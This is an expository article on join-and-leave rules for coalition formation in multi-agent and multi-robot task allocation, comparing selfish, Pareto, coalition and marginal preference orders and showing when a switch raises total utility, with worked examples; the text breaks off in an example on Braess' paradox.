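# Join and leave rules for coalitions in multi-agent task allocation, and whether they raise total utility

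## Tasks, coalitions and total utility

Multi-agent task allocation is the problem of deciding which members of a team should work on which tasks. The members, called agents, may be warehouse robots, drones, imaging satellites or computer programs. Some tasks need one agent and others need several, so the team has to split into groups, and a group that works on one task is called a coalition. The team can do this with a simple procedure. An engineer programs each agent with a ranking of coalitions, which serves as its preferences. The agents then take turns comparing their own coalition with the others they could join, and each moves if it prefers another. The procedure stops when no agent prefers another coalition it could join.

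Dividing agents badly among tasks wastes effort. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse where a small package takes one robot to carry, a medium one takes two and a large one takes three. If the robots pick packages at random or greedily, without coordinating, two of them may set off for the same small package. The larger packages may stay put because nothing brings together the two or three robots needed to carry them.

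### The problem in symbols

There are n agents, numbered 1 to n, and m tasks. Each agent works on at most one task, and any number of agents may work on the same one. C₁ is the set of agents on task 1, C₂ the set on task 2, and so on up to Cₘ, while C₀ is the set of idle agents. An allocation is the list Π = (C₀, C₁, …, Cₘ), in which every agent appears in exactly one set and some sets may be empty. Many papers call an allocation a partition or a coalition structure. *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017), a study of large robot swarms, treats idleness as a "void task" that always yields zero utility.

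The value v(C) of a coalition C is the worth of what the group achieves on its task minus the cost of the work. The empty coalition and the idle group both have value 0. A coalition's value depends on the task, since the same two robots may be worth a great deal on one task and nothing on another. Where the task is not obvious, the notation must include it, as in v({1, 2} on A).

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, define a robot's utility for a task as the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot cannot do the task or its expected cost exceeds the expected quality. A robot with quality 20 and cost 10 therefore has the same utility as one with quality 15 and cost 5. Gerkey and Matarić point out that a group's utility is generally not the sum of its members' utilities. For example, if a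 task needs a particular device and nobody in the group carries it, the group has zero utility for that task, however capable its members are otherwise.

In *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) value a coalition by adding up its members' best score in each skill the task requires. A coalition can therefore be worth less than the sum of what its members would earn alone. Suppose a task needs lifting and sensing. Agent 1 scores 8 at lifting and 2 at sensing, and agent 2 scores 5 and 6. Alone they would earn 10 and 11, a total of 21, but together they earn 8 + 6 = 14 because only the better score in each skill counts.

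The total utility of an allocation is the sum of its coalition values, and the problem is to make that sum as large as possible:

maximise U(Π) = v(C₁) + v(C₂) + … + v(Cₘ)

over all allocations Π that place every agent in exactly one of C₀, C₁, …, Cₘ.

Jang and colleagues instead give each agent its own utility, which depends on the task and on how many others share it, and aim to maximise the sum of these utilities. The two objectives agree whenever the utilities inside each coalition add up to that coalition's value.

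This formula assumes that v(C) depends only on who is in C. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, call this the characteristic form. If agents 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition, its value is the same whether agents 4 and 5 team up or work apart. In the partition form, the coalition's value may change with what the other two do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998), in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, attribute many such effects to shared resources, since a coalition can no longer carry out its plan at the lowest cost once outsiders have used enough of a resource.

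The assumption matters for join and leave rules because it means an agent's move changes the value of only the coalition it leaves and the one it joins. Yang and colleagues rely on this, but it doesn't fully fit their problem. The whole team shares one budget, so whether a coalition can add a member depends on what the other coalitions have spent. Their argument still holds for moves that keep the team within the budget.

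### Two agents and two tasks

An agent's marginal contribution is the value of its coalition with the agent in it, minus the value without it:

v(C) − v(C ∖ {i})

An agent i that has not yet joined C would add v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) by joining.

In a small example, two agents can each do task A, do task B or stay idle, which gives nine possible allocations. Task A is worth 10 and task B is worth 4, and a second agent on the same task adds nothing. The tasks could be two sites to photograph, where a second drone brings back the same pictures as the first.

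| Allocation | Total utility | Marginal contribution of agent 1 | Marginal contribution of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on A, agent 2 on B | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Agent 1 on B, agent 2 on A | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Both on A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 on A, agent 2 idle | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 idle, agent 2 on A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 on B, agent 2 idle | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1 idle, agent 2 on B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
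| Both idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team gets its highest total, 14, only when the agents work on separate tasks. When both are on A, the marginal contribution of agent 1 is v({1, 2} on A) − v({2} on A) = 10 − 10 = 0, since agent 2 would finish the job without help. The same is true of agent 2. Either agent would add 4 by moving to B, where nobody is working, but if both left A, the team would lose the 10.

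The two zeros also show that marginal contributions need not add up to the coalition's value, since they sum to 0 and the coalition is worth 10. The sum can also be too high. Suppose a medium package from the warehouse is worth 6 and takes two robots. Without either one the value drops to 0, so each robot has a marginal contribution of 6, and the two contributions sum to 12. Marginal contribution measures what the team would lose if one agent left, so using it to divide a coalition's value among its members can give them too little or too much. An engineer therefore has to choose what each agent should pursue.

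### A planner, or the agents themselves

A central planner could assign agents to tasks without having them join and leave coalitions. It would collect the value of every possible coalition on every task, compare the allocations and send each agent its assignment. In the example, it would find the highest total utility, 14, and send one agent to each site, and it would not matter which agent went where. Each extra agent multiplies the number of allocations by m + 1, so the comparison takes much more computation as the team grows, but for a small team with dependable radio links a planner is an obvious choice.

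One reason to do without a central planner is that, as Karam and colleagues note, it concentrates computation and communication in one place, and its failure can affect the whole team. A planner can also hold up the team without breaking down. *DynaHMRC* (2026) analyses one failed run in which a central coordinator directed a mixed team of robots. The coordinator counted a tube of toothpaste as progress although it was not on the list of target objects. Once the robots had placed the soap, the coordinator kept treating the job as finished or nearly so and told the team to wait, which left every robot idle. This is a single run, chosen by researchers who were building a decentralised alternative, so it shows how such a failure happens but is little evidence of how often.

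Another reason is that a planner would need to know every agent's utilities, and it might not get them because the robots may belong to different organisations with their own interests. In the swarm that Jang and colleagues model, each agent knows its own utility for every task but not anyone else's, and the agents tell one another only which task each has chosen.

Conditions also change while the work is going on. Saad, Han and colleagues (2010), in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*, consider drones or mobile base stations that travel between scattered sources of data, collect what has queued up there and transmit it to a receiver. Sources appear, disappear and move around. In their scheme the coalitions reorganise through further decisions to join or leave, with no new master plan. (Their model is broader than the one above: one coalition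 may serve several sources, and the sources take part in the choosing as well.)

A typical failure of decentralised choice is duplicated work. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated robots visiting a set of targets while some of their messages were lost. A robot crosses a target off its list when it reaches the target itself or receives a report that another robot has done so. If the report is lost, a second robot may visit the same target. Each target needs only one visitor, so no coalitions form, but an agent that chooses a coalition using an out-of-date list can make the same mistake.

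### Where the coalition view came from

In *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (1995), Shehory and Kraus proposed that agents form coalitions to carry out tasks, and gave a distributed algorithm for doing so. They considered tasks that no agent can do alone and tasks that a group can do more efficiently. Their longer journal article, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998), added overlapping coalitions, tasks that must happen in a certain order, and open systems in which the set of agents changes. Both papers give a ratio bound, a limit on how much worse the algorithm's solution can be than the best one.

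In the same year, Sandholm and colleagues separated coalition formation into three activities: splitting the agents into coalitions, working out the best plan for each coalition, and dividing the proceeds among its members. They note that these interact, since the coalition an agent wants to join depends on the share it would get there. Join and leave rules depend on this interaction, because the division of value is set first, at least as a promise, and the split into coalitions follows from it.

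Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems in robotics by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task takes one robot or may take several, and whether the assignment is only for the present moment or has to plan ahead. Researchers on multi-agent systems use the term coalition formation for the case where robots do one task at a time, tasks may need several robots, and assignment is for the present moment. This is much harder than the version with one robot per task, for which fast exact methods exist. Gerkey and Matarić also assumed that tasks are independent, and a later classification, *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, aims to cover the cases where they are not. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) still uses the same division into disjoint coalitions, for agents that run on large language models.

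### Three separate questions

Suppose both agents in the example start on B, with a total utility of 4. If one of them moves to A, the total rises to 14. The question for any join and leave rule is whether every move it permits raises the total, or whether an agent can sometimes move to a coalition it prefers in a way that lowers the total.

Agents may keep switching coalitions indefinitely and never start work. One agent's departure can give another a reason to follow, which can then give the first a reason to go back.

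When the agents stop moving between coalitions, the natural measure of the result is its total utility as a fraction of the best possible total. If both agents ended on A, the total would be 10 out of 14, or about 71 per cent.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) warns that choosing the best coalition for a single task does not make a system of many coalitions stable, because an agent, or the company that operates it, may still prefer to leave. The main theorem of Yang and colleagues states that the process can converge to a stable allocation, one that no agent wants to leave, and that the best allocation is stable. Both statements can be true even if the process stops at another stable allocation with lower total utility.

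Jang and colleagues prove in separate theorems that agents eventually stop moving between coalitions and that the resulting total utility is at least half the best possible. The first theorem assumes that, on any given task, no agent ever prefers a larger coalition to a smaller one. The second also assumes that a coalition's combined utility never falls when another agent joins.

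## How an agent decides to leave one coalition and join another

### The switch rule

Any procedure in which agents move one at a time needs an exact condition for when an agent should move. Saad and colleagues, in their 2010 paper on wireless agents, call theirs the switch rule. Agent i, currently in coalition C, leaves C and joins another coalition D if and only if

D ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ C

where ≻ᵢ means "agent i strictly prefers". The left side is D with agent i added, because that is the group the agent would actually belong to. D can be any existing coalition or the empty set, in which case the agent starts a coalition of its own. After the switch, C has become C ∖ {i}, D has become D ∪ {i}, and all the other coalitions have the same members as before.

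An agent moves only if it strictly prefers another coalition to its current one. Without this condition, an agent that ranks two coalitions equally could move back and forth between them forever. If the agent prefers several coalitions to its current one, the rule allows a move to any of them, and the algorithm moves it to the one with the highest payoff.

An agent decides alone whether to switch coalitions, but its preferences can take account of what other agents gain or lose, and in three of the four orders defined below they do. Saad and colleagues are therefore slightly misleading when they describe a switch as a selfish decision that the player makes regardless of the effect on others, whatever its preferences are.

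### One turn, step by step

The players take turns, in an order that the simulations draw at random. (In this model the tasks are players too, and may also switch.) On its turn an agent does the following:

1. It looks at the current allocation and lists the coalitions it could join.
2. For each one, it works out what the coalition would be worth with itself added, and what its own payoff would be.
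3. It compares the best of these with its present coalition.
4. If the best one is strictly better, it leaves, joins the new coalition and adds the old one to a record of coalitions it has left, which matters for the proof that the switching ends. Otherwise it stays.

Then the next player has its turn, and the rounds continue until nobody has a switch to make.

The second step can take a lot of computation. In the data-collection problem, some agents in a coalition collect the data, while others act as relays, hovering between the source and the receiver to improve the radio link. The coalition's value depends on how the agents divide these roles. For one coalition of three agents and three sources, two collectors and one relay gave a value of 52.25, one collector and two relays gave 45.19, and three collectors gave 10.59. So to work out its payoff, an agent has to try every division of roles.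 It also has to plan a route around the sources. Saad and colleagues use a quick approximation in which the next stop is always the nearest source.

To decide whether to switch coalitions, an agent must know where each source is, how fast data arrives there, how fast the other agents fly and transmit, and who is currently in each coalition. The operator loads the agents' capabilities before they set out, and a command centre sends them the details of the sources. The decisions are distributed, but much of the information still comes from one place. A source needs much less information. It queries an agent over a control channel for the payoff it would get by joining, and requests to be added if the payoff is acceptable.

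After a switch, the two affected coalitions have to redo their plans and shares. The other agents must learn of the switch before their own turns, or they will compare coalitions that no longer exist. In Yang and colleagues' method, the agents pass a single file around the team. Each agent sees everyone's current choice and the total cost so far, updates its own entry and sends the file on. When nobody wants to change, or after a fixed number of iterations, the agent holding the file broadcasts the final allocation.

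Passing a single file between the agents also ensures that two of them never move at once. In the example of two sites, A worth 10 and B worth 4, two agents on A could otherwise both leave for B at the same time, and the total would fall from 10 to 4. If they take turns, the first moves to B, and the second then sees that leaving would empty A.

Under the switch rule, an agent can leave its coalition and join another without either coalition's consent, so its move can lower other agents' payoffs. Suppose agent 1 is on task B, agent 2 is on task A, and each coalition divides its value equally. Agent 1 earns 4 and would earn 5 as the second agent on A, so it moves if it cares only about its own payoff. Agent 2's payoff then drops from 10 to 5.

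Saad and colleagues also define individual stability, in which members of the receiving coalition can block a move. An allocation is individually stable if no agent can move to a coalition it prefers without making some member of that coalition worse off. Every Nash-stable allocation is also individually stable, since a veto only removes possible moves.

### Preferences from hedonic games

The idea that players rank coalitions by their members comes from economics. Saad and colleagues cite Drèze and Greenberg's *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980) and take their definitions from Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). A coalition formation game is hedonic if each player's payoff depends only on who is in its own coalition, and if the coalitions form from the players' preferences over the coalitions they could belong to.

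*Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2023) gives a stricter version of the first condition, in which a player is indifferent between any two allocations that put it in the same coalition. Each player then only needs to rank the coalitions that contain it. This ranking must be complete, meaning the player can compare any two coalitions in it, and transitive, meaning that if the player prefers C to D and D to E, it also prefers C to E.

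Saad and colleagues note that there was plenty of work on the properties of existing allocations in hedonic games, but that forming the coalitions was a harder problem, which they address with the switch rule. Unlike an economist who studies people, an engineer can also write the agents' preferences.

### Four preference orders

**The selfish order.** The agent compares its own payoffs. If xᵢ(C) is what agent i receives as a member of C, it moves when

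xᵢ(D ∪ {i}) > xᵢ(C)

*On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) uses this comparison, together with the requirement that the members' payoffs add up to the coalition's value. With equal shares, the condition becomes

v(D ∪ {i}) / (|D| + 1) > v(C) / |C|

where |C| is the number of members of C. What a selfish agent does therefore depends on the payoff rule. If the engineer pays each agent its marginal contribution, as Yang and colleagues do, a selfish agent behaves exactly like one that follows the marginal order below.

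**The Pareto order.** The agent must gain, and no member of either coalition may lose:

xᵢ(D ∪ {i}) > xᵢ(C)

x_g(D ∪ {i}) ≥ x_g(D) for every agent g in D

x_g(C ∖ {i}) ≥ x_g(C) for every other agent g in C

The second line lets the receiving coalition veto the move, and the third lets the coalition that agent i would leave veto it. *Coalitional Games for Distributed Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2009) classifies the Pareto order as one of the "individual value orders", which compare each player's own utility rather than the value of the coalition.

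This order is incomplete, so it isn't the kind of ranking hedonic games require. If agent i would earn more in D but a member of D would earn less, the order ranks neither C nor D ∪ {i} above the other. It works better as a filter on moves. Yang and colleagues reject it for their own problem because it makes it too hard for an agent to leave its coalition, which is plausible when a job needs every agent assigned to it.

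**The coalition order.** The agent adds up the values of the two affected coalitions before and after the move, and goes if the sum rises:

v(C ∖ {i}) + v(D ∪ {i}) > v(C) + v(D)

This test doesn't use individual payoffs, so it doesn't matter how the coalitions divide their value. *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) calls the general form of this comparison the utilitarian order, which ranks one way of dividing a group of players into coalitions above another if its coalition values have a larger sum.

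**The marginal order.** The agent compares what it would add to the new coalition with what it adds to its present one:

v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D) > v(C) − v(C ∖ {i})

The two-site example shows how the orders differ. The table gives the numbers agent 1 compares, from before and after the move, when shares are equal.

| Agent 1 considers | Selfish order | Pareto order | Coalition order | Marginal order |
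|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving B, where agent 2 also is, for the empty site A | 2 → 10, moves | Agent 2 also gains, 2 → 4, moves | 4 → 14, moves | 0 → 10, moves |
| Leaving A, where agent 2 also is, for the empty site B | 5 → 4, stays | Agent 1 would lose, stays | 10 → 14, moves | 0 → 4, moves |
| Leaving B, where it is alone, to join agent 2 on A | 4 → 5, moves | Agent 2 would lose, 10 → 5, stays | 14 → 10, stays | 4 → 0, stays |

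In the second row, a selfish agent stays at a site where it adds nothing because half of 10 is more than 4. The Pareto order doesn't help here, since it only rules out some of the moves a selfish agent would make. In the third row, though, it prevents a bad move.

The orders also differ in how much information an agent needs. A selfish agent with equal shares needs only the value of its own coalition and the value each other coalition would have if the agent joined. Under the coalition and marginal orders, an agent also needs the current value of each other coalition and the value its own coalition would have if it left. Under the Pareto order, it needs the payoff of every member of both coalitions, with and without itself.

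### Why the coalition order and the marginal order are the same test

The last two columns of the table agree in every row. To see that this always happens, start with the coalition order:

v(C ∖ {i}) + v(D ∪ {i}) > v(C) + v(D)

Subtract v(D) from both sides:

v(C ∖ {i}) + v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D) > v(C)

Then subtract v(C ∖ {i}) from both sides:

v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D) > v(C) − v(C ∖ {i})

This is the marginal order. Each step also works in reverse, so an agent makes exactly the same moves under either order.

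The algebra relies on v(D) and v(C ∖ {i}) each having a single value, whatever the rest of the team is doing. The 2009 tutorial by Saad and colleagues calls this the characteristic form. Without it, the two orders can give different results. Suppose drones 1 and 2 work together at a northern site for a value of 10, where drone 2 alone would achieve 7. Drone 3 works at a southern site for a value of 5, which would rise to 9 with drone 1's help. Drone 1 adds 3 in the north and would add 4 in the south, so it moves south under both orders.

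Now suppose that two drones transmitting from the south interfere with drone 2's signal, reducing what it achieves alone from 7 to 5. The two coalitions are worth 10 + 5 = 15 before the move and 5 + 9 = 14 after it, so drone 1 stays under the coalition order. But if drone 1 calculates its marginal contributions by imagining itself idle, it still gets 3 and 4, so it moves. Neither test accounts for harm to a third coalition.

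Authors sometimes write the marginal order in a form that looks quite different. Lu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Task-Driven Multi-UAV Coalition Formation Mechanism*, define a "marginal utility order" for drones. For each coalition C that contains agent i, the agent adds its own payoff to the changes that its presence makes to the payoffs of the others:

xᵢ(C) + the sum, over every other member g of C, of [x_g(C) − x_g(C ∖ {i})]

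Agent i compares coalitions by adding its own payoff to the change its membership makes in the other members' payoffs, and prefers the coalition where this total is larger. Lu and colleagues use the Shapley value for the payoffs, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. Shapley payoffs add up to the coalition's value, so the payoffs in coalition C sum to v(C), and the other members' payoffs without agent i sum to v(C ∖ {i}). The total that agent i compares is therefore its marginal contribution, v(C) − v(C ∖ {i}).

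When both agents are on site A, for instance, each has a Shapley payoff of 5, the average of 10 for arriving first and 0 for arriving second. Agent 2 would get 10 alone, so agent 1's score for A is 5 + (5 − 10) = 0, which is its marginal contribution. Agent 1 therefore prefers B, where its score is 4.

The same cancellation happens with equal shares or any other rule that divides the coalition's full value among its members. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the Shapley value determines each drone's share, but the drones would make the same moves without it.

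Marginal contributions can also be negative. In this drone model, a coalition's revenue rises in proportion to its working capacity until the capacity matches what the task needs, then falls in a straight line to zero. For example, a task worth 10 might need a capacity of 5 and earn nothing at a capacity of 10. If a drone with a capacity of 3 joins a coalition that already has a capacity of 5, the revenue drops from 10 to 4, so the drone's marginal contribution is −6 before the cost of flying. A drone that follows the marginal order would leave for any task where its contribution is positive or less negative.

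### The coalition selection rule of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues use the coalition selection rule, under which an agent leaves its coalition for a new one if and only if it prefers the new one. They credit the rule to Ruan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Relative Localization for UAV Swarm in GNSS-Denied Environment*. But Saad and colleagues had already stated the same condition in 2010 as the switch rule, so it dates back at least that far.

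In the 2010 version, an agent may go off on its own, whereas Yang and colleagues don't let an agent return to the idle group once it has joined a task. With their reward, this restriction doesn't block any single move that an agent would strictly prefer. A task's reward adds up the best score in each required skill, so an extra member never lowers it, and no agent would strictly prefer to be idle.

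Their preference order is harder to recognise. They call it the coalition preference order, but further on in the paper it also appears as the "coalition expected order" and the "coalition altruistic preference order". The formula, their Equation 9, compares two sums. In the notation used above, agent i prefers D to C if

uᵢ(D) + v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D) > uᵢ(C) + v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)

where uᵢ(C) = v(C) − v(C ∖ {i}) is the agent's payoff. Each side seems to add the agent's own interest to the interest of the coalition. In fact one of the two parts always vanishes.

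On the right, agent i is already a member of C. Adding it again changes nothing, so v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) = 0, and what remains is uᵢ(C) = v(C) − v(C ∖ {i}). On the left, agent i is not in D. Removing it from D changes nothing either, so uᵢ(D) = v(D) − v(D) = 0, and what remains is v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D). The inequality is now

v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D) > v(C) − v(C ∖ {i})

which is the marginal order again, and therefore also the coalition order.

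A programmer could still misapply the rule by reading uᵢ(D), quite naturally, as the payoff the agent would get after joining D. The left side then counts the agent's marginal contribution twice, while the right side, for the coalition the agent is already in, counts it once. An agent that contributes 10 where it is and would contribute 6 elsewhere would compare 12 with 10 and move, lowering the team's total utility by 4. Counting the contribution twice on both sides gives the correct comparison. The convergence proof by Yang and colleagues has a single marginal contribution on each side, so they must intend to compare the agent's marginal contributions to the two coalitions.

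### The first tests

Saad and colleagues knew of no earlier use of hedonic games in wireless communication. They simulated a square area, 4 km on a side, with a receiver at the centre and data sources scattered around it. Some sources produced voice data and others produced video at four times the rate. In most runs there were five agents, which travelled at 60 km/h. The value of a coalition S, made up of agents and sources, was

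v(S) = δ · L^β / W^(1−β)

Here L is the rate at which the coalition's data reaches the receiver, W is a weighted sum of the times that data waits at the sources, and δ is a price set by the network operator. The weight of throughput relative to delay is β, which lies between 0 and 1 and was 0.7 in most runs. A coalition has zero value if it has only one player or if its sources produce data faster than its agents can carry it. All members, including sources, get equal shares.

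The agents follow the selfish order with two changes. An agent assigns a payoff of zero to any coalition it has left before. If it is the only agent serving its sources, it assigns its current coalition an infinite payoff, so it never leaves. The second change is there because the operator owns the agents and would lose revenue from sources that nobody serves. The sources have other owners, so the second change doesn't apply to them and they may leave at any time.

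The baseline gave each agent an equal group of neighbouring sources. With five agents and up to 25 sources, the average payoff per player was at least 30.26 per cent higher under the switch rule. Total utility was also higher, because the equal shares in each coalition add up to its value. The advantage shrank as the researchers added sources, and at 40 sources the two methods did about equally well. Saad and colleagues explain that, with so many sources for a fixed number of agents, large coalitions have less scope to form and the outcome resembles the baseline's equal division of sources.

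The result also depended on the order in which agents moved. The 30.26 per cent is an average over random orders, and with five agents the worst order did only about as well as the baseline. With 20 sources, three agents did no better than the equal split, but with seven agents even the worst order beat it by 29 per cent. The switch rule had almost no advantage when β was small, so that delay counted for most of the value, but at β = 0.55 its average payoff was 0.55 against 0.46.

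With 20 sources moving at 10 km/h, an average coalition lasted about 124 seconds before it gained members or broke up. At 50 km/h it lasted about 42 seconds, and replanning that often is a real burden for an agent that has to fly between sources.

In this comparison, the switch rule beats one simple way of dividing the work. Saad and colleagues never computed the best allocation, so the comparison doesn't show how much better an allocation could have been. They could have computed it for small cases. Five agents and six sources make eleven players, which can be divided into coalitions in 678,570 ways, few enough for a computer to check one by one.

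*A Coalition Formation Game Approach for Efficient Cooperative Multi-UAV Deployment* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the Pareto order to drones that photograph or monitor a disaster area and send the data to a central drone. Long-distance transmission drains the battery, so the drones form coalitions in which one member, the cluster head, collects the others' data and passes it on. The drones in a coalition share a radio link but may cover quite different ground. The total utility is the value of the area covered minus a weight times the energy spent on transmission.

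Each drone chooses a position and a coalition, and the algorithm alternates between the two. It picks one drone at random and adjusts all the drones' positions for the current coalitions. The selected drone then tries a different coalition, the algorithm adjusts the positions again, and the drone compares its utility in the two cases under the Pareto order. It then chooses between the two coalitions at random, with a higher probability of choosing the better one.

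The main test used ten drones over an area of 50 by 50 cells, each 10 metres wide, and averaged the results of 100 independent trials. It compared the coalition method with a scheme in which the drones positioned themselves for coverage alone and formed no coalitions. The coalition method used less energy and reached a higher total utility at every weight tested. Ruan and colleagues assumed that both methods reach the same coverage, so the gap in utility comes entirely from the energy saved by sending data through a cluster head. The test is good evidence that grouping saves energy when transmission uses a lot of energy. It provides little evidence about the Pareto order in particular, since another order might have produced better groups. Here too, there is no optimum to compare the results with.

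*Group Buying-based Data Transmission in Flying Ad-hoc Networks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares the coalition order with the Pareto order for drones that need overlapping data from a central drone. Drones that want the same item can form a coalition, download it once and pass it along instead of each downloading it separately. With the same selection algorithm, the coalition order gave higher data throughput, while the Pareto order settled in fewer steps.

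## When a switch raises the total and when it lowers it

### What one move does to the total

When agent i leaves coalition C for coalition D, only those two coalitions change in value, so the change in total utility is

ΔU = v(C ∖ {i}) + v(D ∪ {i}) − v(C) − v(D)

Regrouping the terms, as in the step from the coalition order to the marginal order, gives

ΔU = [v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D)] − [v(C) − v(C ∖ {i})]

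When one agent moves, total utility changes by the agent's marginal contribution to the new coalition minus its marginal contribution to the old one. If the agent was idle, the second term is 0, because the idle group is worth nothing with or without it.

In the warehouse example, robot 1 is carrying a small package worth 4, and robot 2 is standing beside a medium package worth 6 that takes two robots to carry. If robot 1 goes to help, it adds 6 and gives up 4, so the total rises from 4 to 6.

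This identity contains no payoff terms. It holds for every move by a single agent, whatever the agent's reason for moving, as long as the coalitions are independent of one another. A preference order guarantees that each move raises total utility only if ΔU is positive for every move it permits.

### Payoffs that follow the total

Now let each agent's payoff be its marginal contribution, uᵢ(C) = v(C) − v(C ∖ {i}). If agent i moves to D, its payoff there is v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D). The change in its payoff is therefore the right-hand side of the identity:

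uᵢ(D ∪ {i}) − uᵢ(C) = ΔU

With marginal payoffs, an agent that gains 3 by switching raises total utility by 3. Total utility is an exact potential for the game, meaning a function of the whole allocation that always changes by exactly as much as the moving agent's payoff, whichever agent moves. Since the switch rule allows only moves that strictly raise the agent's payoff, every accepted switch raises the total. Conversely, any single move that would raise the total would also raise the moving agent's payoff.

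Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined exact potential games in *Potential Games* (1996). The payoff itself has a separate history. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who were looking for goals to give to large groups of learning programs, described it in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) as the "wonderful life utility". The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never existed. An agent's payoff is the team's total utility minus what the total would be if the agent's action were missing:

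U(Π) − U(Π without i)

If coalitions are independent, everything outside the agent's own coalition cancels, which leaves its marginal contribution.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a proof that doesn't require coalitions. Agent i's payoff is the total utility minus a term that excludes agent i. Nothing agent i does can change that term, so any change it makes affects its payoff and the total by the same amount.

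Giving every agent the total as its payoff would align them just as well. Wolpert and Tumer prefer the subtraction because in a large system an agent that receives the total can hardly tell its own effect from everyone else's, and subtracting the total without the agent removes much of that noise. In simulated data networks, where an agent at each router chooses which link to use next, the cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher when agents sent their packets along the lowest-cost path for those packets than when they used the wonderful life payoff. The agents with that payoff did better even though they had to estimate costs that the others knew.

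Arslan, Marden and Shamma applied this approach in 2007 to vehicles that assign themselves to targets. They separated the choice of payoffs, which should align each vehicle with the team's objective, from the choice of a procedure for negotiating an assignment. Yang and colleagues make the same separation and use the wonderful life utility as the payoff.

### The theorem of Yang and colleagues

In Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues claim that the process can converge to a stable allocation and that the best allocation is stable. To prove this, they propose the sum of all coalition values as the potential function, counting the idle group as 0. They then compare two coalitions, D and E, that agent i could join.

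Whichever one the agent joins, its original coalition loses it, so the value of that coalition without agent i appears in both totals and cancels. The coalitions that the agent neither leaves nor considers cancel too. The difference between the two totals is

v(D ∪ {i}) + v(E) − v(E ∪ {i}) − v(D)

The difference between the agent's two possible payoffs is

[v(D ∪ {i}) − v(D)] − [v(E ∪ {i}) − v(E)]

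These are the same four terms, so the sum of coalition values is an exact potential. Yang and colleagues then cite the general result that every such game has a stable allocation. Since there are finitely many allocations, at least one has the highest total. If an agent could raise its payoff by leaving that allocation, the total would rise too, which is impossible. An allocation with the highest total is therefore stable, which is also the second part of the theorem.

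A stable allocation may not have the highest total utility, as a small example in the same reward model shows. Tasks A and B each need one skill, and a coalition earns the best score among its members. Agent 1 scores 10 on A and 8 on B, while agent 2 scores 9 on A and 1 on B. With agent 1 on A and agent 2 on B, the total is 11. If agent 1 moves to B, the total falls to 8, and if agent 2 moves to A, it falls to 10. Neither agent gains by moving, so the allocation is stable. If they traded places, the total would be 9 + 8 = 17, but the trade takes two moves, and whichever agent moved first would take a loss.

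The two parts of Theorem 1 do not together show that the process converges to the best allocation, though readers can easily conclude that they do. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) treats the best allocation and a stable one as alternative goals, which is safer. In *Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study wireless devices that form groups to train models of a radio channel. Each device decides which group to join under an "altruistic" order that counts the payoffs in both affected coalitions. They claim a stable grouping that minimises the estimation error "at least locally", which in this setting is the right claim for an allocation that no single move can improve.

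The same proof works for costs. *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation* (2026) uses it for delivery drones that may belong to several coalitions at once. The potential is the sum of all the drones' costs, and under the paper's cooperative criterion any move that lowers a drone's objective lowers the sum by the same amount. The proof depends on the mover's objective and the total changing together, so it still works when coalitions overlap.

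### Crowding under equal shares

In the two-site example, agent 1 earns 4 on B. Under the selfish order with equal shares, it leaves to join agent 2 on A, where it earns 5, and total utility falls from 14 to 10.

Agent 1 adds 0 to A and was adding 4 to B, so the identity also gives ΔU = −4. Agent 1 gains 1 by taking a share of the value that agent 2 was already producing. With marginal payoffs, agent 1 would stay on B.

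Equal shares have an exact potential too in this example, but it isn't the total utility. For each task, add up what one agent would earn there alone, what each of two agents would earn, and so on up to the number of agents actually present:

P = sum over tasks of v(1) + v(2)/2 + … + v(k)/k

where v(k) is the value of k agents on that task. (This works whenever a coalition's value depends only on its size.) With the agents on separate tasks, P = 10 + 4 = 14. With both on A, P = 10 + 10/2 = 15. When agent 1 moves, its payoff and P both rise by 1 while the total falls by 4. A proof that a game has an exact potential is therefore no evidence that switches raise the total, unless the potential is the total.

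Wolpert and Tumer describe a case of Braess' paradox, in which selfish choices leave everybody worse off. Two routes connect a pair of towns. Each has a narrow stretch, where a driver's cost is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the cost is 50 plus that number. When six drivers split evenly between the routes, each has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. A new road, with a cost of 10 plus the number of drivers on it, then opens between the routes, so that a driver can use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones.

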